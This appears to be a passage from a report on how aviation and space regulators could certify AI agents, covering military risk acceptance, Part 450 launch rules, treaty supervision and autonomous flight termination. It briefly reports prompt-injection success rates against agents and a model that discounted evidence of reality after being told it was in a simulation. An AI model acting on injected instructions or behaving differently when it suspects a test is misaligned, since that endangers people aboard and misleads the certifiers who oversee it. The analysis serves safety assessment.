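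Deliberate attacks don't fit an hourly rate because the attacker chooses when they happen. An agent that reads messages from outside the aircraft could face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In Gray Swan's tests, these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their method because they treat failures as random.

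### Evidence from simulators

Most of the failure-free test runs that an applicant could afford would come from simulators. Simulators leave things out. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to MCAS, for example, omitted the alarms. Engineers can check a simulator against real flights and allow for the differences. This is easier for conventional software, which computes the same command from the same numbers whether they come from a sensor or a simulator.

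An agent built on a language model can also react to signs that it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents. In one, testers told a model that it was in a simulation, and the model then discounted signs that its surroundings were real. Simulator results are evidence about flight only if the agent behaves the same way in both. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. It may also accept risks that it would otherwise avoid if it mistakes a real emergency for an exercise.

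More simulated runs would not solve this. Suppose the agent completes 30,000 simulated emergencies without a fatal error, but mistakes one real emergency in 100 for an exercise and fails in a tenth of those. It would then fail in one real emergency out of 1,000, ten times the rate that the simulations seemed to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally of its own tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

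Engineers can test the agent without a simulator by running it on real flights with its outputs disconnected. The agent receives live data while the pilots fly, and the engineers compare its choices with the crew's. This works well for a network that detects other aircraft, because the images it receives do not depend on its answers. But if the crew diverts to Denver when the agent would have chosen Colorado Springs, all the data the agent receives afterward comes from a flight it did not choose. The engineers can then evaluate its choice of airport but not what it would have done next.

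## Can military authorities accept what civil ones cannot?

An applicant who cannot produce the evidence for a civil certificate usually has to cut back the function or give up. In the armed forces, a named official can instead review a written estimate of the risk, sign to accept it and let the aircraft fly.

*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes how military authorities can accept software risks that civil ones cannot. The US Department of Defense sets development and testing tasks according to how critical the software is, much as DO-178C does. If developers leave some of those tasks undone, the appropriate authority may accept the remaining risk. Civil rules have no such provision, and software that falls short of its required assurance level can prevent the whole aircraft from being certified.

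### One state in three roles

The Chicago Convention does not require military aircraft to meet civil airworthiness rules, so each state decides how to judge its own. In the United States, the same department often sets the requirements for an aircraft, owns it, flies it and approves it. *Airworthiness* (Department of the Air Force, 2025) covers design, production, operation and maintenance in a single policy.

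The US Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires each service to appoint a general, admiral or civilian equivalent as the airworthiness authority that approves its aircraft. The authority's office must be "sufficiently independent" of the people buying and flying the aircraft. In the Air Force, the authority is the head of Materiel Command, who still serves under the same Secretary as those people.

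Air Force designs must "substantially comply" with the criteria before they enter service. But if there is no time for an assessment, a commander may fly the mission anyway with whatever precautions are practical.

### From a missed criterion to a signature

Most of the American criteria come from a US Department of Defense handbook, *MIL-HDBK-516 Revision C* (2014), which applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It is guidance only, and the airworthiness authority uses it to choose the criteria for each aircraft.

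The Air Force published a successor, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026, according to the consultancy Dayton Aerospace's notice *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). The new edition separates the checks required before flight testing from those that can wait until operations. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace predicted that it would apply only to new contracts, drop most criteria about the development process and give each standard a specific, measurable metric. Those changes ought to help makers of trained networks more than makers of agents, because nobody has a metric for how well an agent chooses to divert an aircraft.

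When an aircraft does not meet an airworthiness criterion, the programme's engineers follow the steps in the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020). Suppose an uncrewed jet has a learned controller whose testing falls short. The engineers first ask whether the shortfall creates a hazard, such as the jet flying into a house. They rate the severity of the resulting accident and estimate its probability per flight hour or per flight. A matrix combines severity and probability into a score from 1, the worst, to 20. They then list precautions, such as staying over a test range, and rescore the risk with those in place.

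The technical airworthiness authority or a delegate approves the scores, and a different official accepts the risk for a stated period. If that period is the aircraft's whole life, the programme must repeat the assessment at set dates and inform the official's successors.

The table gives the scores for accidents in the worst severity class, which covers any accident that could cause a death or a loss of $10 million. The last column shows how many failure-free hours would support each probability under the 3/T rule.

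| Probability per flight hour | Air Force term | Risk | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Frequent | High (1) | None |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Probable | High (2) | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Occasional | High (4) | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Remote | Serious (8) | 300,000 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium (12) | 3 million |

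A fatal accident expected once in two million hours would thus count as a medium risk, although that rate is 500 times the civil limit for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane. The Air Force uses the matrix to decide how senior the people reviewing a shortfall must be, not to set design targets. A High risk in operational flying must go to the head of Materiel Command, the Air Force's chief of safety and the commander of the command that will fly the aircraft, among others.

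The assessment also has to estimate total losses. If 50 aircraft each fly 400 hours a year for ten years, and the estimated rate is one crash in 200,000 hours, the official is accepting about one crash. Civil certification has no step at which someone signs to accept an expected accident.

An agent with access to the controls would start as a High risk on test evidence alone, and remain one until it had flown 300,000 hours without a fatal error. Engineers who can't calculate a probability may choose a verbal description instead, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and record their reasons. For an agent, that description could be a hopeful guess. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS also rested on recorded reasons.

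The Air Force has made risk acceptance quicker. Under a memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2024), acquisition officials need to accept a major programme's design risks only once before the first flight. The test centre then manages the risks of testing, and the programme must report any new High risk at once. For experiments, the organisation's own chain of command assesses the risk, accepts it and approves the flight, on the reasoning that engineers learn what the risks are by flying. But combining those three jobs removes some of the separation between the people who want a flight and the people who judge it.

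The two main military approvals are a type certificate and a flight release, and each must cite the accepted risks. When a standard assessment isn't reasonable, the US Air Force can do a reduced one and issue a special flight release after somebody has accepted the risk. An AI agent could fly under such a release without meeting every software criterion.

### The same gap in the military rules

The services can accept risk where criteria for AI are missing, but they have not written those criteria themselves. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) tells programme offices that neural networks and similar software typically fail to meet some of the handbook's verification expectations. It says offices that use such software in safety-critical functions may have to design special architectures and write their own tailored standards, and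 should talk to the airworthiness specialists early.

NATO's airworthiness code for fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, excludes "non-deterministic flight", which an earlier edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2017), defines as flight whose profile is not determined beforehand or whose actions the crew cannot predict. The code derives from EASA's rules for small aeroplanes and aims at a comparable level of safety, so that military drones can share airspace with other traffic. The current edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), keeps the exclusion and leaves excluded subjects to national authorities, to be handled through other approvals and extra conditions.

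NATO's definition depends on what the crew can predict, so even a frozen network could fall under the exclusion, but a drone that returns to base by a programmed route when its radio link fails would not.

Australia's military regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), also separates programmed automation from non-deterministic operation. DASA's *Certified Category UAS* accepts the third edition of the NATO standard for drones that fly over populated areas, with supplements. Automated responses to emergencies are already covered because they are programmed for each mission. For non-deterministic operation, the applicant must propose design requirements and get them approved, but only for behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness. A company with an AI agent would therefore have to write its own rules and persuade DASA to adopt them, as in a civil project under special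 conditions.

Military work on AI standards has lagged behind civil work, according to Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), which proposes a new NATO standard for certifying such systems. The thesis uses a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling as its case study. American officials chose the same task when they tried to agree on a method.

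### A corridor behind the tanker

To refuel in flight, a US Navy pilot steers a probe into a drogue, a basket at the end of a hose. Costello and Adams describe a two-day online meeting in June 2021 at which officials from the three services, NASA and the FAA worked through this task with engineers from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and others. They used a generic receiving aircraft so that competitors could speak openly.

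Uncrewed aircraft had already done the job with little human involvement, in a NASA programme in 2006 and with the X-47B in 2015. Both flew under interim flight clearances, which require several precautions and aren't meant for general fleet use. The group wanted a route to a permanent clearance for an aircraft that nobody could supervise.

In its design, conventional software and satellite navigation bring the receiving aircraft to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. A neural network then finds the drogue in a camera image, and the aircraft's control software steers the probe into the drogue. After contact, the aircraft returns to satellite navigation, pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet so that fuel can flow, and then backs away.

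Two boundaries limit what the network can make the receiver do. One is a zone around the tanker that the receiver may never enter. The other is a "corridor of autonomy", a volume behind the tanker that contains the drogue's usual position and some room for it to move. The receiver may act on the network's output only if it will stay inside the corridor, and an independent monitor of conventional design checks that it stays there.

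Suppose, for illustration, that the corridor allows the drogue to swing 6 feet to either side. If turbulence swings it 8 feet, the receiver has to wait. If the network instead places the drogue 2 feet to the left of its true position, the aircraft is still inside the corridor and the monitor does not intervene, so the probe may hit the rim or tear the hose. The corridor protects the tanker from a collision, but evidence that the network is accurate inside the corridor has to come from learning assurance, which the group borrowed from EASA. Otherwise, an official has to accept the risk of a damaged hose.

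The group thus replaced a pilot's judgement with a boundary. That is a large change, because present clearances rely on the pilot to handle everything engineers did not foresee. Costello's dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, explains that a naval flight clearance certifies an aircraft in the hands of a qualified pilot. A commanding officer grants that qualification largely on trust in the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. Uncrewed aircraft also need a qualified operator, and in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu found no existing method for certifying a vehicle to make the decisions now reserved for pilots. The Defense Department's 2024 policy still requires every operator to be a qualified person.

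A machine in the corridor does not get this open-ended trust. It may act only within the boundary, which works for a task in a small volume behind a tanker. An agent that has to choose an airport after a loss of cabin pressure needs that trust. Costello and Adams's framework also recommends human oversight as an additional precaution against unpredictable behaviour, even though the group assumed that nobody would be able to step in.

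### Learned control in the air

The Air Force flew an aircraft with machine-learned software before it had criteria for certifying such software. The X-62A VISTA, a research F-16, first flew under the control of AI agents in December 2022. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

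This was acceptable because safety pilots with a conventional control system could take over if an agent did something dangerous, so the agent did not have to be reliable. The flights are good evidence that a team can update and fly learned controllers quickly under such supervision, but they provide little evidence about failure rates. Even if every flight lasted two hours and nothing went wrong, 42 hours would show only that the agents failed less than about once in 14 hours.

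Collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters, have no seat for a safety pilot. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The Air Force's 2025 policy requires an aircraft to be assessed and approved before it first flies for the service. For contractor-owned aircraft, the 2024 memorandum lets the Air Force rely on FAA certificates if the flights remain civil, or add its own assessment if they do not.

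When nobody is aboard, the official accepting the risk can leave out the loss of a crew. People on the ground are still in danger, and Defense Department policy requires someone to identify that risk and accept it at the appropriate level. Testing over empty land reduces the danger, as flying over open water does for Skyways' drone. The aircraft's makers also separate the software that plans tactics from the conventional software that keeps the jet flying, so that the conventional software can enforce limits on the tactical software.

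### What a civil authority could borrow

Risk acceptance depends on a mission that justifies the danger and on people who have agreed to face some of it. A test pilot in the X-62A knows what is flying the aircraft and has a switch to stop it. An airline passenger has no such knowledge or control and expects the authority to have checked the aircraft already. People living under a flight path have not agreed to the risk, even in the military case, where an official accepts it on their behalf. A general can weigh that risk against the defence of the country, whereas an FAA official considering a cargo company's aircraft would mostly be weighing it against lower costs.

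Civil authorities accept weaker evidence in some cases. They relaxed requirements for Autoland because the alternative was an aircraft with an unconscious pilot, and the FAA can waive rules for a drone over the Gulf. Civil authorities could make such decisions clearer by borrowing from military practice. A waiver for an agent could name the official responsible, state the estimated accident rate and the expected number of accidents, and expire on a fixed date unless somebody repeats the assessment. Written estimates would also make it harder to approve an agent just because it seems to work.

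The corridor transfers more easily to civil use because it limits the aircraft's behaviour without requiring bystanders to accept more risk. A civil drone could follow a learned landing system inside a fixed volume above its own pad, with a conventional monitor and a way to climb out.

Military flying could also provide operating experience that civil applicants lack. But a fleet of 100 drones, each flying 300 hours a year, would need ten years without a dangerous decision to support a claim that the agent meets the civil limit for major failures, which is a long time to leave its software unchanged.

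## Is there a spaceworthiness certificate for an acting AI to obtain?

No spaceworthiness certificate exists for most civil missions. In the United States, companies that sell seats on spacecraft tell customers that the government has not certified the vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. Private passengers in SpaceX's Crew Dragon get this warning too, although NASA certified the capsule in November 2020 to carry its own astronauts.

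To see which approvals would apply to an AI agent, suppose a company builds a refuelling spacecraft whose agent has the goal of keeping six customers' satellites fuelled. The craft launches on another company's rocket. The agent decides which satellite to visit next and docks with it, and after five years the craft returns to Earth for a refit.

### What a launch licence protects

The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries under Part 450 of its regulations. Under the eCFR's *§ 450.45 Safety review and approval*, the test is whether the applicant can fly "without jeopardizing public health and safety and safety of property". The payload's owner is responsible for whether it works afterwards.

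The eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* sets numerical limits on this risk. Expected casualties among the general public may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and the same limit applies separately to re-entries. No single member of the public may face a risk above one in a million. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). If every one carried the maximum permitted risk, about one public casualty a year would be expected.

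These limits don't cover the people on board. Suppose an agent pilots a passenger capsule during re-entry, loses control once in 100 re-entries, and kills everyone aboard when it does. Over empty ocean, each failure might have one chance in 100,000 of hurting someone outside the capsule. The expected number of public casualties is then 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per re-entry, a thousandth of the limit. The agent would meet the limit even though each passenger had one chance in 100 of dying.

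The limits also apply only during launch and return. For an orbital launch, they apply from liftoff until the craft reaches orbit, and for a return, they apply starting with the last health check before the craft leaves orbit. The refuelling craft's agent could be switched off during the climb, but the FAA would still want proof that it stays off, because a thruster firing inside the rocket could endanger people below.

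The agent's decisions count in full during re-entry, and Part 450 does require human approval at this stage. Each operator must appoint a mission director with authority to give final approval to proceed. Its procedures must also state, by name or job title, who may give the "go" and who may order an abort. An on-board system may do the health check before re-entry, so the agent could report that the craft is ready, but it could not be the mission director.

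The rule doesn't specify how far in advance approval must come. A company might ask its mission director to approve, months ahead, any re-entry that meets a written list of conditions. That resembles what regulators did with Autoland's criteria for choosing an airport. This approach would work much less well if the condition were "when the agent thinks best".

Under the eCFR's *Subpart D—Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License*, a licensee is responsible for public safety and must fly as it described in its application to the FAA. An agent that improvised a better descent than the one in the application could also put its owner in breach, even if nobody was hurt.

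### How the FAA grades software in command

Section 450.141 is the closest American civil space law comes to examining the AI itself. It covers any software that could endanger the public by working as intended, working in an unintended way, or not working. The operator must write safety requirements that are "complete and correct", trace them to test evidence, and control every released version. A team independent of the developers must test safety-critical software. Operators also need a policy for verifying products they buy, which would include a language model from an outside supplier.

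The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a non-binding circular, describes several ways to decide how much of this work a program needs. One uses five categories from a Defense Department standard to grade software by its control over a hazard. The top category, "Autonomous", is for software that controls hazardous hardware with no predetermined way for a person or another system to catch a mistake and intervene. In the next category, "Semi-Autonomous", an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. An agent alone would be Autonomous, but adding a run-time monitor and a backup would make it Semi-Autonomous. The grade depends on the software's control and the hazard's severity, regardless of whether engineers wrote the software or trained it.

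The FAA also recommends in the circular that, if a hazard develops too fast for people to step in, the process that makes the vehicle safe start, run and finish with no human action. Automatic systems that destroy a straying rocket are a familiar example. But the FAA also recommends that crews on board or on the ground be able to override any automatic safing function, and it suggests that software accept an "abort" command from the ground at any time.

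None of the changes to Part 450 that the FAA proposed in autumn 2026 concerns how software makes decisions. The five October proposals cover subjects such as lightning and electronic applications. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that three more followed on 9 November, with comments open until 9 December. One would let operators switch a flight-abort system off for one phase of flight and back on for a later one. Another would apply a simpler safety test to craft whose orbits decay naturally, if they break up into small enough pieces. That test would not apply to a craft the operator can still steer, so a refueller whose AI agent has failed could face a simpler test than one whose agent still works.

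The FAA plans a broader overhaul of its space licensing in 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The future of Section 450.141 may also be uncertain, since the contents of the FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report* include a recommendation on computing systems that applies "should FAA keep § 450.141".

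### The people on board

Congress has barred the FAA until 1 January 2028 from making most rules to protect the occupants of commercial spacecraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) traces this "learning period" to a 2004 law that set it at eight years. Congress has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024.

The FAA can still restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. It can also set requirements for crew, such as qualifications and medical checks, because it treats the crew as part of the system that protects the public. If a company replaced its pilot with an AI agent, the agent would come under section 450.141, which protects people outside the vehicle, instead of the crew rules. The FAA could restrict the agent for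 the passengers' own safety only after such an injury or event.

In 2023 the FAA estimated it would need about five years after the limit ended to publish a final rule, which would now mean about 2033. The agency told Congress that year that both it and the industry were ready for a new framework. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, finding no urgent need for one. Congress may also extend the limit again.

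### Nobody's job in orbit

The FAA reviews a payload before launch but has no authority between arrival in orbit and the start of re-entry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the craft's radio and applies rules on debris, and the Office of Space Commerce, part of the Commerce Department, licenses Earth-observing cameras. Satellite servicing, orbital computing, private space stations and work on the Moon mostly fall outside these powers. The refuelling craft would take nearly all its actions in orbit, where no American agency has general authority.

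Successive governments have tried to fill the gap. Payload's *Commerce Unveils One-Stop Licensing Proposal For Novel Space Missions* mentions a 2023 Biden administration plan to divide the authority between departments. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports that several Congresses and administrations failed to agree on a scheme.

The current attempt follows an executive order of August 2025. After a draft in December 2025, the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposed a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification" for each mission. Despite its name, it would not attest that a spacecraft is fit to fly. The applicant would describe the craft and its operations, including when and where they take place, and promise to meet agreed conditions. The office would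 decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree. The application's listed contents do not cover how on-board software makes decisions, although the office says the contents will partly depend on the activity.

The proposal also reverses the burden of proof that an applicant for an aircraft certificate bears. The office would have to approve a mission unless it found one of four grounds for refusal:

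- the applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments
- the mission could harm national security
- it could break international obligations or damage foreign relations
- it could create unacceptable danger to space operations or the public

An agency that objects would have to show that the risk is specific and compelling, that its proposed condition would work, and that nothing less restrictive would do. "Generalized concerns" would not be enough on their own. The argument that nobody can predict what the refueller's agent will do next would probably count as a generalised concern. Evidence that the agent had approached the wrong satellite in three out of 100 simulations would be specific, but the official would need test results that the application doesn't clearly call for. The first ground may be more useful to a sceptic, because a company that can't foresee its agent's actions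 may struggle to show that it can keep promises about them.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026), issued in August, invited companies to a pilot phase in which a certificate "will have no direct legal effect" on its own, and participants still need their FCC and FAA licences. The office received close to 40 submissions. It chose Cowboy Space Corp., Portal Space Systems, SpaceMD and Starcloud, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*. In November 2026 the office published a first version of the application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*.

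Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* argues that the scheme appears to bypass the law on how agencies make rules. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certification may add to the uncertainty it is meant to remove. For an AI agent, the larger weakness is that a company with a difficult case can choose not to apply.

### Acceptance by the customer

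Agencies that buy or fly spacecraft examine software more closely than the licensing authorities do, because they stand to lose the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* notes that the responsible agency has authority over safety for purely governmental launches and re-entries.

NASA (2022) sets its agency-wide software rules in NPR 7150.2D, which expires in March 2027. *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* (Tashakkor, 2024) notes that centres, programmes and projects can add their own. NASA asks that safety-critical software start in a known safe state, check prerequisites before sending a hazardous command, reject hazardous commands that arrive out of order, and be able to put the system in a safe state. No single software action may start a known hazard. The FAA's circular refers applicants for launch licences to the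 same list.

When NASA astronauts are aboard, the agency's human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2, also apply. NASA has long required that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. It also wants functions whose loss would be catastrophic to work without help from Earth, so it accepts, and sometimes requires, spacecraft that act without mission control.

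The table sets some of these clauses against an agent that chooses its own steps.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | How an agent would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements are complete and correct | Part 450 | Fails for its choices, though engineers can write complete limits on them |
| Independent team tests safety-critical software | Part 450 | Passes |
| Critical code is structured so that people can follow its decisions | FAA circular | Fails |
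| No single software fault starts a hazardous operation | FAA circular, NASA software rules | Passes only if something separate checks its commands |
| Software rejects dangerous commands sent out of order | NASA software rules | Passes if conventional software does the rejecting |
| Tests show the effect of every condition in safety-critical code | NASA software rules | Passes, but on weak evidence |
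| Crew can override the automation | NASA human-rating rules | Passes if the crew have controls, time and warning |
| Urgent safing needs no human action | FAA circular | Passes |

The test-coverage clause is the most worrying because a faulty neural network can meet it. It uses the same measure as DO-178C's Level A, which the faulty flare network met, and an agent's neural network would meet it just as easily. The agent meets several other clauses only when ordinary software is placed between it and the hardware, as in the run-time assurance design.

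NASA also lets designated technical authorities approve departures from its rules and accept the remaining risk, much as Air Force officials do. Such an approval could be enough to fly an AI agent on an uncrewed probe, since a failure might lose a publicly funded spacecraft but would endanger few people. NASA's software handbook now has topics on AI in software engineering and software assurance, so the agency is at least collecting advice on the subject.

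European agencies and companies work to standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. The ECSS standard on operating spacecraft describes four levels of on-board autonomy. At the lowest, E1, people on the ground control the mission and the craft handles only limited safety matters. The refueller would be at the highest level, E4, where the craft replans its own operations to reach a goal, which is close to a definition of an AI agent.

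ECSS, unlike Part 450, thus has a name for what the agent does, but having a name for it does not amount to approval. The ECSS software standards still call for requirements, tracing and tests, in amounts that depend on how bad a failure would be. The machine-learning handbook that ECSS published in November 2024 gives guidance on developing and verifying learned functions but, as a handbook, sets no requirements. A customer could cite the software standards to refuse the refueller's agent, or tailor them in the contract to accept it.

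### Britain, the European Union and military space

Britain doesn't share the American gap. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, a company needs a licence to launch from the United Kingdom or to operate a satellite from there. The older Outer Space Act 1986 covers what British companies do in space from abroad. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, can attach conditions to a licence and give directions to its holder. A British refueller would therefore have to explain its operations to the regulator before it started. But the licence covers the operator's activity, and British law creates no separate approval for the software that decides what to do.

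The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national laws with common rules on safety, resilience and sustainability. The Parliament and the Council must agree on the text, and the Commission proposed that it apply from 2030. The safety rules cover areas such as avoiding collisions and limiting debris. They would regulate where the refueller goes and what it leaves behind, so an agent that avoided debris well could satisfy them regardless of its reasoning.

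The American military has the closest thing to a spaceworthiness certificate. Its space programmes have used the term "space flight worthiness" for a senior commander's certification before launch that the system can perform its mission and that the significant risks are known and acceptable. This covers the mission itself, which Part 450 leaves out. As with military airworthiness, though, the commander may knowingly accept an unproven agent. The certificate also covers only one system on one occasion, so a private company couldn't use it to sell the refueller to anyone else.

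### Authorization and continuing supervision

The national laws are underpinned by Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". American officials cite this article as the reason for the new certification.

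An agent with no human supervisor can plausibly satisfy these words. Article VI requires the state to supervise the company and doesn't mention supervising each action of a machine. Satellites have always spent much of their time out of contact with the ground, following stored instructions. Supervision can be "continuing" if a regulator receives reports, can ask questions and can withdraw permission, even if nobody is watching at every moment. The Office of Space Commerce has adopted something like this reading in its proposal, which relies on light measures such as periodic attestations, with closer review if the mission changes materially, credible signs of non-compliance appear or new safety concerns arise. A new version of the refueller's agent could count as a material change, since the office lists changes to safety-critical systems as an example.

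The opposing argument is that the drafters asked for supervision in addition to authorisation, so supervision must add something to the original permission. The permission for a conventional satellite already describes most of what will happen, and an occasional report can confirm it, but the refueller's permission describes a goal. The company can attest only to what it knows, and it may learn of the agent's decisions only after the agent has acted on them.

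Suppose the company has contact for ten minutes in each 90-minute orbit. If the agent starts moving towards another satellite from 200 metres away at 10 centimetres a second, it arrives in 33 minutes, well within the gap between contacts. If the satellite belongs to another country, Article IX of the treaty also matters, because it requires a state to consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe would cause them potentially harmful interference. A government cannot do this if it learns of the manoeuvre an hour later.

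Liability adds to the difficulty. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state pays for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight regardless of fault. It pays for damage in orbit only if the state or persons for whom it is responsible were at fault. An AI agent is not a person, so the owner of a damaged satellite would have to find fault in somebody's decision to build, license or launch the refueller. Reed and colleagues' worry about foresight applies here too.

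The permissive reading fits the text better, but it holds only while the authorisation specifies what the agent may do. The state has something to supervise if the agent may approach six named satellites, whose owners have agreed, inside volumes that conventional software enforces, but not if it may approach any satellite it judges useful, even with a monthly attestation.

Aviation has a single approval process, which an agent with access to the controls cannot yet pass. The American refueller would face several smaller reviews. The FAA would confirm that the agent is off during launch and examine its part in the re-entry, the FCC would look at radio frequencies and debris, and the Commerce Department would consider the rest if the company asked. In the five years between launch and return, the agent could make thousands of decisions near other people's satellites without any American authority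 being required to examine how it makes them.

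## How have autonomous decisions been accepted in space?

Spacecraft already take many actions on their own because people are too far away or too slow to approve each one. A radio signal can take twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, and a rocket that veers off course can threaten a town in seconds. Launch ranges, licensing authorities and space agencies have accepted such decisions most readily where the machine had few actions to choose from.

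### Destroying a straying rocket

Launch ranges need a way to break up a rocket that leaves its safe path. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. An autonomous flight termination system lets computers on the rocket make that decision without a human command.

Engineers load the computers with rules before each launch. Under one common type of rule, the computer calculates where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment, and fires the explosive charges if that point crosses a line on the map. Suppose the point is moving at 5 kilometres a second late in the climb. An officer who needs four seconds to notice, decide and send the command must start 20 kilometres before the limit, while a computer that needs a fifth of a second can wait until one kilometre before it.

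NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes the only such software the US Space Force had approved at the time. The software consists of a core program, a "wrapper" that fits the core to a particular rocket, and a mission data file. Reviewers can therefore examine the core once and concentrate on the rest for each new rocket and flight.

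Letting a computer destroy a rocket was easier to accept than letting one choose a route, although destroying a rocket is the graver action. The designers based the computer's rules on those that range officers already applied, so the authorities were approving a faster way to carry out their own policy. Testers know beforehand whether the rocket should survive each simulated flight, so they can check the computer's decision. The system can take only one action, and if it does so wrongly on an uncrewed launch, the usual loss is the rocket and its cargo, because the operator has kept people away from the area below. The required reliability depends on the possible harm. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) reserves the strictest grade for rockets whose foreseeable failures could each be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties.

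The American system has two sets of computers and sensors, and either can fire the charges. The table shows the effect of letting either set act alone, assuming that each computer makes each kind of mistake once in 1,000 relevant flights and that the computers fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to destroy a straying rocket | Destroys a healthy rocket |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
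| Two, and either can fire | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two, and both must agree | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, with a majority vote | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Letting either computer destroy the rocket protects the public but raises the risk of losing the rocket unnecessarily. NASA explains that uncrewed systems make this tradeoff throughout their design, and that many faults within the safety system itself will destroy the vehicle. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may do so, and the system may have to delay the explosion while the crew escapes. Software that is acceptable on a cargo launch may therefore be unacceptable on the same rocket with people aboard.

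Japan's Kairos rocket was lost because of this preference. Its third flight ended 68.8 seconds after liftoff on 5 March 2026, at an altitude of 29 kilometres. Its maker, Space One, told reporters that it had found "no significant abnormalities" in the flight before the explosion, according to GMA Network. The company later said that noise from static electricity had interrupted communication in one of two safety channels, according to TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026). The other channel then destroyed the rocket before the first had finished resetting. Mynavi News' *3度目の挑戦も成功ならず、自律飛行安全システムに問題発生の可能性* explains that Space One had designed it to do this because, with only one channel working, a single further fault would leave the rocket with none.

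Kairos's safety system also ended the rocket's first flight, in March 2024. *3rd time's the charm?* reports that the computers terminated the flight after five seconds because speed and thrust were lower than expected. TECH+ suggests that a person might have let the rocket continue.

In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its expected path and its safety system issued the destruct command, according to the FAA's letter to SpaceX (2023). Aerospace America reports that every detonator fired, but the vehicle broke up only after an unexpected delay. In run-time assurance terms, the monitor worked but the backup was too weak. When the FAA (2023) closed its investigation, SpaceX's 63 corrective actions included more analysis and testing of the safety system.

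### Moving out of the way

A satellite that avoids collisions has more to decide, including whether to move, when and how far. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which numbered more than 10,000 by June 2026, make these decisions on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a joint paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA and SpaceX, describes how they do so.

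About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours and checks whether it will stay inside its assigned box, a small region that keeps it in formation. If it will drift out, the software plans a thruster firing. The software then checks the planned path against a list, sent from the ground, of objects that will pass nearby. If any encounter is too risky, it revises the plan until the path meets the safety limit. The ordinary plan locks twelve hours ahead, after which only the collision-avoidance software may change it. The satellite sends its final plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

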